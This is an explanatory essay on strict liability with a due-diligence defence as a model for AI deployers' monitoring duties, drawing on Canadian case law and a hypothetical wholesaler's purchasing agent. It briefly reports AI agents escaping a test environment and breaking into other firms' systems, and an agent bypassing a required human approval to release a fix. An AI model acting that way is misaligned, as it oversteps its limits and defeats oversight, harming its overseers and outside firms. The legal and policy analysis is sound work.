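# Strict liability with a due-diligence defence as a model for AI deployers' monitoring duties

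## What the rule is and why it is proposed for companies that run AI agents

Strict liability with a due-diligence defence is a legal rule that holds a company liable for a harmful event unless it proves to a court that it took reasonable precautions to prevent the event. A prosecutor or regulator has to prove that the event happened and that the company was responsible for the activity behind it, but not that anyone at the company intended the harm, knew about it or was careless. Lawmakers and judges in several common-law countries have applied versions of the rule to pollution, food and the working hours of minors, and Britain has extended it to bribery, tax evasion and fraud. The rule also appeared in a 2026 proposal about harm caused by AI systems.

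Supporters of the rule hope that companies will take care, and monitor what their AI systems do, if they may later have to prove that they took care. Whether companies do this or only collect paperwork depends a good deal on the terms of the defence.

### From intent to absolute liability

Liability rules differ in what the accuser must prove and in how much having been careful helps the defendant. The table lists the five that matter here, starting with the one that is hardest on the accuser.

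| Rule | What the accuser must prove | What the defendant's care achieves | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent or knowledge | The act and a guilty state of mind | Rarely matters, since mere carelessness is no offence | Perjury: the witness knew the statement was false or did not believe it |
| Negligence | The act, the harm and a lack of reasonable care | No liability unless the accuser proves carelessness | Causing death by careless driving |
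| Strict liability with a due-diligence defence | The act or event | Frees a defendant who proves it | Possessing undersized lobsters |
| Strict liability with penalty mitigation only | The act or event | Lowers the penalty | Importing goods that contain North Korean materials |
| Absolute liability | The act or event | Nothing, as far as guilt goes | Speeding |

The leading judgment on the due-diligence defence is the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). In it, Justice Dickson discussed an earlier case about a Canadian fish company that had more than 60,000 pounds of lobsters on its premises, some of them, unknown to the company, below the legal size. He read that case as meaning that the Crown did not have to prove knowledge, but the company could have defended itself by showing that it had done everything possible to find out. The company had not done so, since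 its employees were taking the lobsters out of boxes for packing and a responsible manager could have learned their size without much difficulty.

Dickson also described a driver convicted of speeding who had relied on his speedometer, which a police test at the scene showed to be broken. The first appeal court acquitted him. The Ontario Court of Appeal restored the conviction because it classed speeding as an offence of absolute liability, where a reasonable mistake is no defence.

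e.l.f. Cosmetics, a Californian company, imported false eyelash kits from two Chinese suppliers. About 80 percent of the kits contained materials from North Korea. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) enforces American sanctions, and according to its *Enforcement Information for January 31, 2019* (2019), the company's staff do not appear to have known. Its supplier audits had checked product quality but not the origin of the materials. The company still paid $996,080 to settle 156 apparent violations, which was 45 percent of the base penalty of $2.2 million. The mitigating factors were the staff's apparent ignorance, a clean record, the small place of the imports in the company's business and its cooperation. OFAC gave no credit for care, because it judged the sanctions compliance programme "either non-existent or inadequate".

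The regimes in the last two rows of the table are more alike than they appear. Dickson pointed out that judges hear evidence of care at sentencing even where it cannot affect guilt. OFAC's regime differs mainly in having published guidelines on what lowers a penalty.

Before the middle rule, Canadian courts had tended to see a choice between requiring proof of a guilty mind and imposing absolute liability. Supporters of absolute liability argued that it pushes people to take more precautions, and that prosecutors cannot prove a state of mind in every petty case. Dickson replied that there was no evidence of a higher standard of care under absolute liability, and asked why a person who already takes every reasonable precaution would take more, knowing that care is no defence. This is a good reply about precautions, but it overlooks that people can also respond by doing less of the risky activity.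 *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) argued that only liability without a defence makes a firm count the full social cost of its business when it decides how much to produce. On this account, a firm that can escape liability by being careful will do too much of the activity that causes harm.

"Strict" liability means different things in different areas of law. In Canadian regulatory offences, it has meant since 1978 that defendants can avoid liability by proving they took care, while "absolute" liability doesn't allow that defence. Six years earlier, an Ontario judge had treated the two words as synonyms. In tort, the law of private claims for compensation, "strict" usually means that the defendant pays however careful it was. Sanctions authorities use the word in much the same way. Thomson (2022), in *New enforcement powers*, announced that Britain's sanctions office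 would impose civil penalties on a strict basis, meaning that it would still have to prove a breach, but no longer that the person knew of it or had reasonable cause to suspect it.

English criminal lawyers use the term "strict liability" less consistently. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes Britain's corporate bribery, tax and fraud offences as strict liability "subject to the defence" of adequate or reasonable procedures, while WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) calls the fraud offence a strict liability offence outright. Both descriptions fit the fraud offence. The Solicitors Journal's *Corporate crime and the senior manager test* notes that older British offences in consumer protection and public health often carry a due-diligence defence too. Anyone assessing a "strict" rule therefore needs to check what happens to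 a defendant who proves that it was careful.

### Why AI agents raise the question

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, using tools such as payment systems or databases. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person asking an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into steps, searches for hotels, buys the flights and prepares an itinerary. A system that only drafts text would leave the person to make the bookings.

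The developer is the organisation that built the underlying model, and the deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system for its own purposes. There are often other firms between them, which supply the agent's tools or combine the model and tools into a product. One company can hold several of these roles. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a report by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) on discussions among more than 20 lawyers it convened, describes these roles. It notes that the European Union's AI Act sorts the same firms more roughly into "providers" and "deployers".

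Rules that depend on intent or knowledge are the first to become hard to apply to AI agents. An agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be prosecuted or sued. A court has to look for the intent or knowledge in a human being or a company, and it may not find it. The Law Commission imagines a company that lets an AI system write and send all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements bring in more investment, and it sends them without any human reading them. Making such statements knowingly or recklessly is a crime in Britain. But the company did not know of any particular statement, and it was reckless only if it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. If the prosecution cannot prove that either, no one has committed the offence, even though investors were deceived.

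Negligence depends on what a reasonable person could have foreseen, not on a guilty mind, and agents sometimes act in ways that nobody planned for. One member of the Singapore group described an agent that had fixed a bug in a company's software. The head of engineering was supposed to approve any change before it went live, but he was off work in another time zone, and the agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix. It is disputed how far such surprises defeat a negligence claim. Some in the group observed that courts generally ask whether the *type* of harm was foreseeable, not how it came about. A company that runs a trading agent can foresee financial loss, even if it could not have foreseen that the agent would steal from other users' accounts. The Law Commission makes a similar point about a household robot, saying that unexpected outcomes are to be expected with AI. Foreseeability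 therefore looks like a smaller obstacle than people often suppose. It is harder for a claimant to establish what reasonable care would have been and prove that it was missing.

The best argument for making the defendant prove its care is that the claimant has trouble getting the evidence. An outsider who suffers a loss cannot see what instructions the deployer gave the agent, which accounts it could reach, or whether anyone read the alerts. The developer may protect the technical details as trade secrets, and expert analysis is expensive. Some of the Singapore lawyers thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what had gone wrong inside a machine-learning system, while others thought that courts had coped with similar difficulties before. In 1978 the Supreme Court of Canada gave the same reason for placing the burden on polluters. It said that normally only the accused knows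 what it did to avoid the breach, especially when it is "a large and complex corporation".

A reverse burden of proof is fair on the question of how a deployer supervised its AI agent, because the deployer holds that evidence. It is much less obviously fair on the question of how the developer trained the model. The deployer usually lacks that evidence and may understand no better than the victim why the agent acted as it did.

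*Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) makes the most direct proposal to apply the rule to AI. It starts from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing internally with reduced safeguards escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and at least one other firm. Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which made commercial sense but meant that no court would examine OpenAI's precautions. Slabe thinks no existing crime squarely fits what happened. Under the offence he proposes, the prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. The company would avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

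Slabe compares this with two alternatives. Mihailis Diamantis would have courts treat the AI's conduct as the company's own, much as American courts already do with an employee's. Slabe objects that the quality of the company's safeguards would then not affect its guilt, and that courts would have to infer a state of mind from patterns of injury. Gabriel Weil would make developers of the most advanced AI pay compensation even if they had taken care. Slabe is sympathetic to that where the aim is to compensate victims, but he thinks that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction carries and deter useful work. The Singapore group split over much the same issue in private law. Some feared that liability without a defence treats a firm that paid for testing exactly like one that did not. Others replied that both firms released something they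 knew to be unpredictable, and that acting responsibly should not by itself excuse either.

The offence Slabe proposes, as worded, applies to a company that both developed and deployed the system, so it would cover OpenAI but not the far larger number of businesses that rent an agent and put it to work. Extending the rule to those businesses requires a further argument, and the natural one is that the deployer has control. The deployer picks the task, decides what the agent may access and is the one in a position to watch it from day to day. IMDA records a similar view, that deployers should handle the risks of their particular use because a developer cannot anticipate them all. It also records the opposing view, that developers have the most control over the model and should carry more of the responsibility.

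### An invented example: the wholesaler's purchasing agent

An imaginary food wholesaler buys from suppliers in several countries and sells to shops and restaurants. It uses an AI purchasing agent that runs on another company's model. The agent compares and chooses suppliers, places the orders and pays from the wholesaler's account. No employee approves individual orders, but a purchasing manager looks through each week's orders afterwards. The wholesaler is the deployer, and the company that built the model is the developer.

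Three things could go wrong. First, the agent could pay a sanctioned party. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) explains that a business owned 50 percent or more by blocked persons is generally blocked too, even if no list names it, so a simple name check would miss it. If American sanctions law applies to the wholesaler, its position is close to that of e.l.f. Cosmetics, in that good precautions would reduce the penalty but not remove liability.

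The agent could also buy unsafe food from a cheap new supplier with a false hygiene certificate, and the wholesaler could sell it on. In countries that allow the defence, the wholesaler could end the case by proving due diligence. Or the agent could order a small grower's entire lettuce crop and cancel by mistake after the harvest. The grower would first rely on its contract with the wholesaler. If the contract gave it no claim, it might have to prove negligence. The wholesaler's supervision of the agent is the same in all three cases, but how much it helps the wholesaler varies.

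### Preventive and policing measures

The wholesaler can spend money on two kinds of precaution, which Arlen and Kraakman distinguished in their work on crimes by employees. Preventive measures make a violation harder or less likely without changing the chance that it is discovered. For the wholesaler, these would include a list of approved suppliers, a cap on payments, and a lock that stops the agent from paying a new bank account. Policing measures, which are monitoring, investigating and reporting, raise the chance that a violation is discovered. The manager's weekly look at the orders is a weak example. Others are tracing a supplier's owners after an odd payment and reporting the findings to the authority.

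Some of the original examples apply to employees but not to software. Arlen and Kraakman counted higher salaries for law-abiding managers as prevention, and they valued policing largely because employees who expect punishment behave better. An AI purchasing agent has no salary or career to lose. Financial controls and screening carry over well enough. Policing is still useful because it can stop an error before the agent repeats it many times, and because the threat of punishment can still influence the people who configure the agent, who have careers to lose.

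Some tools both prevent violations and supply information to the authority. Software that checks payments against sanctions lists is preventive when it stops a payment, but American rules also require the company to report a blocked or rejected transaction to OFAC within 10 business days.

A payment lock lowers the number of violations and so the penalties the wholesaler can expect. Close reading of the agent's payment records may lower that number too, but it also reveals violations that no one outside the company would have noticed. If the purchasing manager goes through last year's payments and finds one to a blocked company, the wholesaler now knows about a breach that the authority might never have discovered, and has to decide whether to report it.

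## What a company must prove in court

The wholesaler's precautions help it in court only if it can prove that it took them and a judge thinks they were enough. In Canada, *Sault Ste. Marie*, a 1978 judgment about a rubbish dump, is the origin of the rules on how a company proves this.

### The city and its contractor

In 1970 the city of Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario, hired a company, Cherokee, to dispose of all its refuse. Cherokee chose a site beside a creek, buried the freshwater springs there and piled up garbage until the mound sloped steeply to within twenty feet of the water. A court convicted Cherokee of polluting the creek. Prosecutors also charged the city under a provincial law that made it an offence to discharge pollutants into water, or to cause or permit their discharge. One court acquitted the city, a second convicted it, a third quashed the conviction and a fourth ordered a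 new trial.

The main dispute was whether the prosecution had to prove that the city knew what was going on. The Supreme Court of Canada answered by dividing offences into three classes: true crimes, which require a guilty state of mind, strict-liability offences and absolute-liability offences. For a strict-liability offence, the prosecution must prove the prohibited act beyond reasonable doubt, but the defendant has to prove its care only on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). Offences that protect public welfare, such as those on pollution and impure food, are strict-liability offences by default, so a company can use the defence even where the statute doesn't mention it. A legislature can move an offence into another class by using words such as "knowingly", or by making it clear that guilt follows from the act alone.

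Justice Dickson doubted that absolute liability makes anyone more careful, but he also thought it was unfair, and that objection would stand even if absolute liability were shown to reduce pollution. He argued that punishing people who did nothing wrong violates the basic principles of criminal law and may make them cynical about the law. Supporters of absolute liability said that the penalties were usually slight and carried no stigma. Dickson replied that fines of $20 or $25 had grown to thousands of dollars, with possible imprisonment for a second offence, and that a conviction is a disgrace however much one plays it down.

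The city had not presented evidence aimed at this defence, so the court ordered a new trial.

### A system, and checks that it works

Dickson also explained what reasonable care means for an employer charged over an employee's act. The employer must not have directed or approved the act. It must have set up a proper system to prevent the offence and taken "reasonable steps to ensure the effective operation of the system". An employer can't take those steps without checking how the system works in practice, so the defence already includes a duty to monitor.

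This duty can extend to a company's directors, as it did in the 1992 prosecution of Bata Industries and three of its directors over liquid industrial waste that had got into the ground. *The Decline and Fall of the Due Diligence Defence?*, a 2024 review of the Canadian cases by Keen, Manhas and Bouhid, reports that the company proved neither that it had a proper system nor that it had taken reasonable steps to keep one working. The judge asked whether the directors had made sure that managers set up a system, reported back on it periodically and told the board promptly of any serious breach. Directors could reasonably rely on the reports they received, but they had to react "immediately and personally" once they knew that the system had failed.

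Monitoring can also stop without anyone in charge noticing. At a gold mine in British Columbia, an outside laboratory stopped testing the waste water because the mine had stopped paying its bills. The court accepted that the mine's president, Mossman, did not know about the unpaid bills or that routine testing had ended, but in 2023 it convicted him on 13 counts, partly because he had no "fool proof system" to ensure that monitoring took place. His main defence was a technical one, and a higher court later reversed the decision in part. Keen and colleagues rightly object that "fool proof" is a much higher standard than "reasonable", but it still seems fair to expect a company to notice when its test results stop arriving.

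Dickson's test requires the wholesaler to check that its preventive system works, but does not oblige it to report what it finds to an authority. Of the policing measures that Arlen and Kraakman describe, the defence therefore rewards monitoring and perhaps investigation, but it gives a company no direct reason to disclose a violation.

### How much care is reasonable

Canadian judges often start from five factors that a Yukon court listed in 1981: how serious the harm could be, how likely it was, what alternatives the defendant had, how much skill one could expect of it, and how far the causes were beyond its control. An Ontario court expanded the list to fourteen in 1992, adding factors such as industry standards, economic considerations and how promptly the defendant responded to the problem. No formula combines them. In general, the more likely and the more serious the harm, the more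 a company has to do.

The oil-sands company Syncrude lost on these factors. It stored waste from its mine in a pond about the size of 640 football fields. In April 2008 a thick mat of bitumen covered much of the pond, and about 1,600 waterfowl landed there and died. Syncrude used mainly noise cannons and scarecrows to keep birds away, and the judge accepted that such devices can work. But the company had too few cannons, had cut equipment and staff, and had not put cannons around the edge of the pond before the birds arrived. Syncrude blamed record snowfall for the delay. The judge thought that such snow was rare but not unprecedented, and that a reasonable operator would have done more.

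A judge acquitted the owners of the cargo ship *Marathassa*, which had leaked fuel oil into English Bay, off Vancouver. The leak happened because the shipbuilder had installed alarm sensors badly, creating small holes in a fuel tank, and had left debris that kept a valve from closing. The crew had tested the alarms regularly and could not have seen the defect. They were also extensively trained in preventing spills, and the yard had built the ship under detailed regulation and outside audit. The judge accepted both reasonable care and reasonable mistake of fact as grounds for acquittal. Reasonable mistake of fact is a branch of the due-diligence defence for defendants who honestly and reasonably believed in facts that would have made their conduct innocent.

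The *Marathassa* is an encouraging precedent for a deployer whose agent fails because of a hidden flaw in the model. It would help most if the deployer, like the shipowner, could point to demanding construction standards and independent checks on the supplier's work. A deployer with only the supplier's assurances would have a weaker case.

Judges have not settled how precisely a company must be able to foresee what goes wrong. In 2002 the British Columbia Court of Appeal asked whether the company could have foreseen the offence itself, rather than pollution in general or the specific cause. It then decided in the company's favour because the cause, an unusual microbiological process that ate through fuel pipes, was unforeseeable. Two years earlier the same court had upheld a conviction of Imperial Oil over a fuel additive that harmed fish. The supplier had given no warning and no published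 research suggested a danger, but the majority thought that a company of Imperial Oil's size, with its access to experts, could easily have tested the substance. If courts treated AI agents like the additive, a large deployer could not excuse itself by saying that nobody had published research on the failure.

Keen and colleagues think judges in such cases increasingly look back from the accident and ask whether the company could have done anything more, which brings strict liability close to absolute liability. They add that a mistake-of-fact defence seems less exposed to hindsight, so a company may do better by showing that it never identified a risk than by showing that it identified the risk and managed it imperfectly. That would give companies a reason to avoid keeping records of risks.

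Two of the three authors are partners in a business law firm, and the third is a lawyer at Rio Tinto Alcan, which lost one of the cases they criticise. They discuss selected cases and do not count how often the defence succeeds. Ignorance is not always a safe strategy either. Gibson Energy, which let chlorinated water escape into a creek, had relied on a wrong toxicity threshold from an enforcement officer, but the court rejected its plea of mistake because the company should have known about its own water. Some judges do resist hindsight. The Safety Mag's *Ontario court overturns Sudbury's workplace safety convictions in fatal-risk crane collapse case* describes a 2022 accident in which a lifting platform tipped over when a wheel sank into a hidden underground vault. The city of Greater Sudbury had searched its archives, building permits and planning records beforehand and found no trace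 of the vault. When the appeal judge asked what more the city could have done, the prosecutor suggested laser scanning and then, since vegetation would have blocked that, digging up the site. The judge took these suggestions as a sign that the city had done all it reasonably could.

### Whose care counts

A company's head office may take care even when one of its branches does not. Dickson held that courts should judge a company by the care taken by the people who are its "directing mind and will". He cited *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court.

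A Tesco supermarket displayed a wrong price because its manager failed to supervise the store properly. Tesco had a chain of supervision from the top of the company down to its stores, and had instructed the manager in how to operate it. Under the Trade Descriptions Act 1968, a defendant could avoid conviction by showing that the offence was due to the "act or default of another person" and that it had itself taken all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. (British food-safety law uses similar words.) The House of Lords decided that the store manager was "another person" and not the company, so Tesco's defence succeeded.

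Less than six weeks after the decision, an MP complained in the House of Commons that nobody had expected the Act to let a large firm escape "simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, *HC Deb 10 May 1971 vol 817 cc12-4*, 1971). The minister saw no need to change the Act. Tesco also had to prove its own precautions, but the rule does favour large companies, because more layers between the directors and the shop floor mean more people to blame. Courts don't apply it everywhere. In *Tesco Stores Ltd v Brent London Borough Council*, a 1993 case under the law on video sales, the court treated an employee's knowledge of a customer's age as the company's own. Britain's newer failure-to-prevent offences also make it harder for a company to escape liability by blaming a subordinate, since they make it liable for crimes by people acting on its behalf unless it had proper prevention procedures.

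Under a statute worded like the 1968 Act, a deployer almost certainly could not blame its AI agent as Tesco blamed its manager, because an AI agent is not a person in law. A retailer that replaced its store managers with AI agents would lose Tesco's excuse unless it could trace the error to a particular employee who had configured an agent badly or failed to monitor it.

The developer is a legal person, so a deployer could try to blame it. Under *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd v Nattrass*, an "act" is any physical act that causes the offence, while a "default" is a failure to do something that one had a legal duty to do. A deployer might argue that releasing a faulty update was an act of the developer. To argue that the developer had failed to test the model or warn about a weakness, it would need a contract or law that required the developer to do so. It would still have to prove its own care. The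 Canadian defence does not require the deployer to show that someone else was at fault, so the dispute there would be about the deployer's own precautions from the beginning. Some newer statutes bar the excuse that an AI system acted alone.

### Care in choosing and watching a contractor

Most deployers rent their agents from other companies, so the law on contractors is as relevant as the law on employees. In 1978 Dickson said that a householder who pays for garbage collection is probably not responsible if the collector dumps the garbage in a river, while a large corporation that hands industrial waste to a small, inexperienced local firm probably is. Responsibility depended on whether the defendant could and should have controlled the activity. A city could not avoid responsibility by hiring someone else, because it had the power to set contract terms and pass by-laws.

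The court returned to the subject in a case about a death at a road construction site. Greater Sudbury had hired Interpaving to repair a water main and put it in charge of safety on the site. In September 2015, an Interpaving employee reversed a road grader through an intersection and killed a pedestrian. The site lacked the fence and signallers that safety regulations required. Interpaving pleaded guilty. The city argued that it was not responsible as an employer because it had not controlled the work.

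The Supreme Court of Canada split four to four in *R. v. Greater Sudbury (City)* (2023), which left a lower court's ruling against the city in place. Justice Martin, writing for the four judges who would uphold that ruling, held that under Ontario's workplace safety law the prosecution does not have to prove that the city had control. The city can raise its lack of control as part of its due-diligence defence. Otherwise, she argued, each company on a site would point to another that had more control, and the prosecution would have to untangle arrangements that the companies know best. When assessing the defence, a court can consider how much control the owner had, whether it delegated the work because it lacked the expertise, whether it vetted the contractor, and whether it monitored the contractor effectively.

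Three of the dissenting judges thought that this would make every employer on a site answerable for everything. They wrote that making a company responsible for measures it cannot carry out adds only "illusory braces", and that companies may neglect a shared duty because each assumes another is performing it. That last objection is serious for AI agents, because the deployer, the developer and the firms in between could each assume that another is reading the alerts.

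The case went back to the Ontario courts, which decided that the city had been careful enough. According to the Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *R. v. Greater Sudbury (City)* (2024), the city had used Interpaving on about 40 projects in the previous five years and required its workers to take a safety course. It had passed on complaints from the public, raised concerns about signs, crosswalks and fencing, and attended progress meetings. About two weeks before the death, a city employee had warned Interpaving about traffic chaos at the intersection. The prosecution argued that this evidence, along with the city's right to suspend the work for any reason, showed that the city was in control. The judge found no evidence that the city had ever used such powers. Gowling WLG's *The risk equation in construction* reports that Ontario's Court of Appeal refused on March 31, 2025 to hear a further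 appeal, so the acquittal stands.

This result is fairly generous to the city. The city noticed problems and passed them on, but the fence was still missing on the day of the accident, and the city had never used its power to stop the work. The appeal judge could only look for a clear error by the trial judge, not reweigh the evidence, so the decision shows only what a court may accept. It is also awkward to give an owner credit for leaving its powers unused. A deployer that has seen warning signs and can switch off its agent at any moment should not count on the same treatment.

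The University of British Columbia failed to establish the due-diligence defence. In 2014 a specialist contractor repairing the refrigeration at the university's ice rink poured an ammonia solution into a storm sewer, and investigators later found about 70 dead fish in a creek. The university said that it had relied on an expert. But its chief engineer, who had no training in what happens to storm water, was present, told the contractor not to use an indoor drain and allowed the use of the sewer. The university also had a policy on storm drains but had never introduced it at the rink.

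### Is it fair to make the defendant prove its care?

Suppose that after hearing all the evidence, a judge thinks it exactly as likely as not that a company took reasonable care. If the prosecution had to prove carelessness beyond reasonable doubt, the judge would acquit the company. Under the reverse burden, the judge must convict it despite a real doubt about whether it did anything wrong.

In a case against the builder Ellis-Don, Ontario's Court of Appeal held that requiring the builder to prove its precautions violated the presumption of innocence in Canada's Charter of Rights, and that nothing justified the violation. A worker had fallen to his death when a temporary wooden structure gave way under him in an elevator shaft on the thirteenth floor of a building site. The court held that a builder should only have to raise a reasonable doubt. Kehoe (1991), in *Ellis Don and Strict Liability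 for Provincial Offences*, criticised the court for applying criminal-law principles mechanically. He argued that criminal law condemns conduct such as violence and dishonesty, while regulation sets minimum standards for activities that society wants to continue. He also feared that the ruling would lead companies to pay less attention to safety. Kehoe was then training in the office of Ontario's Attorney General but wrote in a personal capacity.

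The Supreme Court largely agreed with Kehoe in October 1991, in a case about misleading advertising by the travel agency Wholesale Travel. Strantz explains in *Beyond R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* that the court found the reverse burden infringed the presumption of innocence but was a justified limit on it. The court thought enforcement would be virtually impossible if prosecutors had to prove negligence beyond reasonable doubt. It also reasoned that a business that chooses to enter a regulated field accepts the burdens that come with it.

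Another argument for the reverse burden is that it gives deployers of AI agents a reason to keep good logs and read them. Gaps in the logs count against a deployer that has to prove its diligence. If it only had to raise a doubt, the gaps could help it, because the prosecution would struggle to prove what nobody had recorded.

The courts' answer is less secure on stigma. In 1978 Dickson cited the disgrace of a conviction as a reason to allow a defence at all. In 2023 the four judges who ruled against Greater Sudbury defended the reverse burden partly by arguing that an employer convicted of this kind of offence would face no stigma. It is hard to accept both arguments. The difficulty is greater for Slabe's proposed AI offence, because he wants a conviction to express condemnation. The more it does so, the less the offence resembles the regulatory offences for which Canadian courts have accepted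 a reverse burden.

### The wholesaler's agent on trial

In a hypothetical case, the wholesaler's purchasing agent buys contaminated lettuce from a new supplier whose hygiene certificate is false. Customers fall ill, and the wholesaler is put on trial in a country that follows the Canadian test.

The company would first have to show that it had a proper system. Instructing the agent to buy only from certified suppliers would probably not be enough, since false certificates are foreseeable and can lead to serious harm. A better system would stop the agent from ordering from any new supplier until someone had confirmed the certificate with the body that issued it. The judge would compare this precaution with what other wholesalers do, and would notice that it takes little more than a phone call.

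The wholesaler would then have to show that it checked whether the system worked. The purchasing manager's weekly review of the orders is some evidence of this, but he sees them after the agent has paid, and a list of orders doesn't reveal a forged certificate. The evidence would be stronger if he had also tested the block by entering a fictitious supplier with a bad certificate, and checked that the software was still recording refusals. A month without refusals could mean that every supplier was sound or, as with the gold mine's missing laboratory results, that the check had stopped running. The wholesaler should also be able to show why it chose this agent and what it did when earlier orders looked odd.

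The wholesaler would struggle to plead mistake of fact. The defence requires an honest and reasonable belief, and if the agent accepted the certificate without any employee looking at it, nobody at the wholesaler believed anything about that supplier. At most, the directors believed that the agent checked certificates properly, and they would need some grounds for that belief.

If the manager had skipped his weekly reviews, the directors could argue, as Tesco did, that the lapse was his, not the company's. They would have to show that they had told him what to look for and had some way to check whether he did the reviews.

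## How the rule changes spending on prevention and monitoring

The purchasing manager's reviews take working hours, and testing the certificate check would take more. A company that watches its costs will weigh that time against the penalties it could avoid. Economists and legal scholars have modelled this comparison and found that the threat of a fine can give a firm a reason to monitor less closely.

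### What the firm pays and what society pays

Suppose that the wholesaler spends x on preventive measures and m on monitoring in a year. Let p be the chance that its purchasing agent causes an incident that year, q the chance that the authority learns of an incident once it has happened, and F the fine. If the law allows no defence, the wholesaler's expected cost is

x + m + p·q·F

Society's expected cost is x + m + p·H, where H is the harm from an incident. It excludes F because a fine only moves money from the wholesaler to the state, and q because an incident does the same harm whether or not the authority learns of it. A good liability rule would make the cheapest choice for the wholesaler also the cheapest for society.

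A lock that stops the agent from paying new bank accounts always lowers the expected fine, because it reduces the probability of an incident (p) without changing the probability that the authority learns of it (q). Suppose that an incident causes £1 million of harm and carries a £1 million fine, that the authority learns of 20 percent of incidents, and that the lock cuts p from 10 to 7 percent. The lock then prevents £30,000 of expected harm but saves the wholesaler only £6,000 in expected fines. The wholesaler would buy it for £5,000 but not for £10,000, even though society would still gain at the higher price.

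The fine is too low because most incidents never come to light. The standard remedy is to divide the harm by the chance of detection, which gives £5 million here. Cox (1997), in *Private Litigation and the Deterrence of Corporate Misconduct*, works through the same calculation in dollars and doubts that real penalties come close to the result. He cites two studies of American federal sentencing by Mark Cohen, both using figures that are now more than thirty years old. In the earlier one, covering 1984 to 1987, the median sanction was 13 percent of the harm. In the later one, total sanctions approached the harm but stayed below it, so they did not make up for the offenders who were never caught.

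### Why a fine can discourage monitoring

Monitoring also lowers p, but it can raise q. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that a company liable without a defence may therefore monitor too little, or not at all. Arlen and Kraakman later listed ways a firm's own findings reach the authorities. American prosecutors can demand a company's records, and the company has no right against self-incrimination. Some statutes punish managers who fail to report violations, and others pay employees who report them.

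Suppose a close reading of the wholesaler's payment records costs £15,000 a year, cuts p from 10 to 6 percent and raises q from 20 to 50 percent. These figures are invented, but they keep the proportions of Arlen and Kraakman's example, in which monitoring cuts the number of wrongs from five to three and raises the chance of detection from one-fifth to one-half.

Without monitoring, the expected fine is 10 percent of 20 percent of £1 million, or £20,000. With monitoring, it is 6 percent of 50 percent of £1 million, or £30,000. The wholesaler would spend £15,000 on monitoring and its expected fine would rise by £10,000. But the same spending would reduce the expected harm from £100,000 to £60,000, a £40,000 benefit to society.

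A higher fine doesn't help. At £10 million, the expected fine is £200,000 without monitoring and £300,000 with it, so the wholesaler has ten times as much reason not to monitor. At these detection rates, monitoring would have to cut p below 4 percent to reduce the expected fine, and below 1 percent to recover its own cost if the fine is £1 million.

The problem is worst for violations that are easy to miss. If the authority learned of 80 percent of incidents anyway and monitoring raised this to 90 percent, the expected fine would fall from £80,000 to £54,000 and the wholesaler would monitor without further encouragement. The authority is probably more likely to learn of contaminated lettuce that sends people to hospital than of a payment to a firm that a sanctioned person secretly owns. The threat of losing customers doesn't solve the problem either. Arlen and Kraakman point out that the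 market works much like strict liability without a defence, since customers who leave when they hear of a violation give the firm the same reason not to look for it.

### Discounts and full defences

One solution is to fine a firm less if it monitors. With a 50 percent discount, the wholesaler would expect to pay £15,000 in fines and £15,000 for monitoring. The total of £30,000 is still more than the £20,000 it expects to pay if it doesn't monitor. Monitoring becomes cheaper only when the discount exceeds about 83 percent.

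However, this threshold depends on the size of the fine. If the full fine were above £3 million, a 50 percent discount would be enough, because the cost of monitoring would be small compared with the saving.

A full defence makes monitoring worthwhile for the wholesaler even with a £1 million fine, because it pays £15,000 for monitoring instead of facing an expected fine of £20,000. But if monitoring cost £25,000, the wholesaler would skip it and risk the fine, even though society would still gain £15,000 from monitoring.

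A full defence also means that the firm doesn't pay for the £60,000 of expected harm that remains after monitoring, so other people bear it. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, is the classic source for Arlen and Kraakman's objection that a defence encourages too much of the risky activity. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* gives the example of a driver who keeps to a reasonable speed and will probably escape liability even if the trip was hardly worth making. As a result, people drive carefully but too much.

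The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose the purchasing agent saves the wholesaler £50,000 a year compared with human buyers, who for simplicity are assumed never to cause an incident. Under a full defence, the wholesaler is £35,000 better off with the agent after paying for monitoring. Society is £25,000 worse off, because the monitoring and the remaining harm together cost £75,000. A court would examine how well the wholesaler supervised the agent, but would be much less likely to ask whether the purchasing was worth automating.

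This is a serious objection to a full defence, but it does not show that liability without a defence is better in practice. With a £1 million fine and 20 percent detection, the wholesaler doesn't monitor and expects to pay for only £20,000 of the £100,000 of harm. The remaining £80,000 is more than it would leave unpaid under a full defence. Strict liability without a defence is better only if the authority sets fines high enough to make up for undetected incidents.

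The argument is also weaker for deployers that are not businesses. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, reviews work suggesting that making a city or a charity pay for all the harm it causes could lead it to do too much or too little, because ordinary market pressures don't govern what it does. For businesses, a further obstacle is that courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, a practice Shavell (2018) criticises in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. If courts kept to that practice, strict liability could stop applying to AI agents once their use became common.

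### Two fines instead of one

Arlen and Kraakman propose a composite regime, which imposes a high penalty on firms that neglect monitoring and reporting and a lower but substantial one on firms that do both. Each penalty is the harm divided by the chance of detection. For £1 million of harm, the wholesaler would pay £5 million without monitoring (a 20 percent chance of detection) and £2 million with it (a 50 percent chance).

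| Rule | Yearly cost without monitoring | Yearly cost with monitoring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million fine, no defence | £20,000 | £45,000 | Not monitoring |
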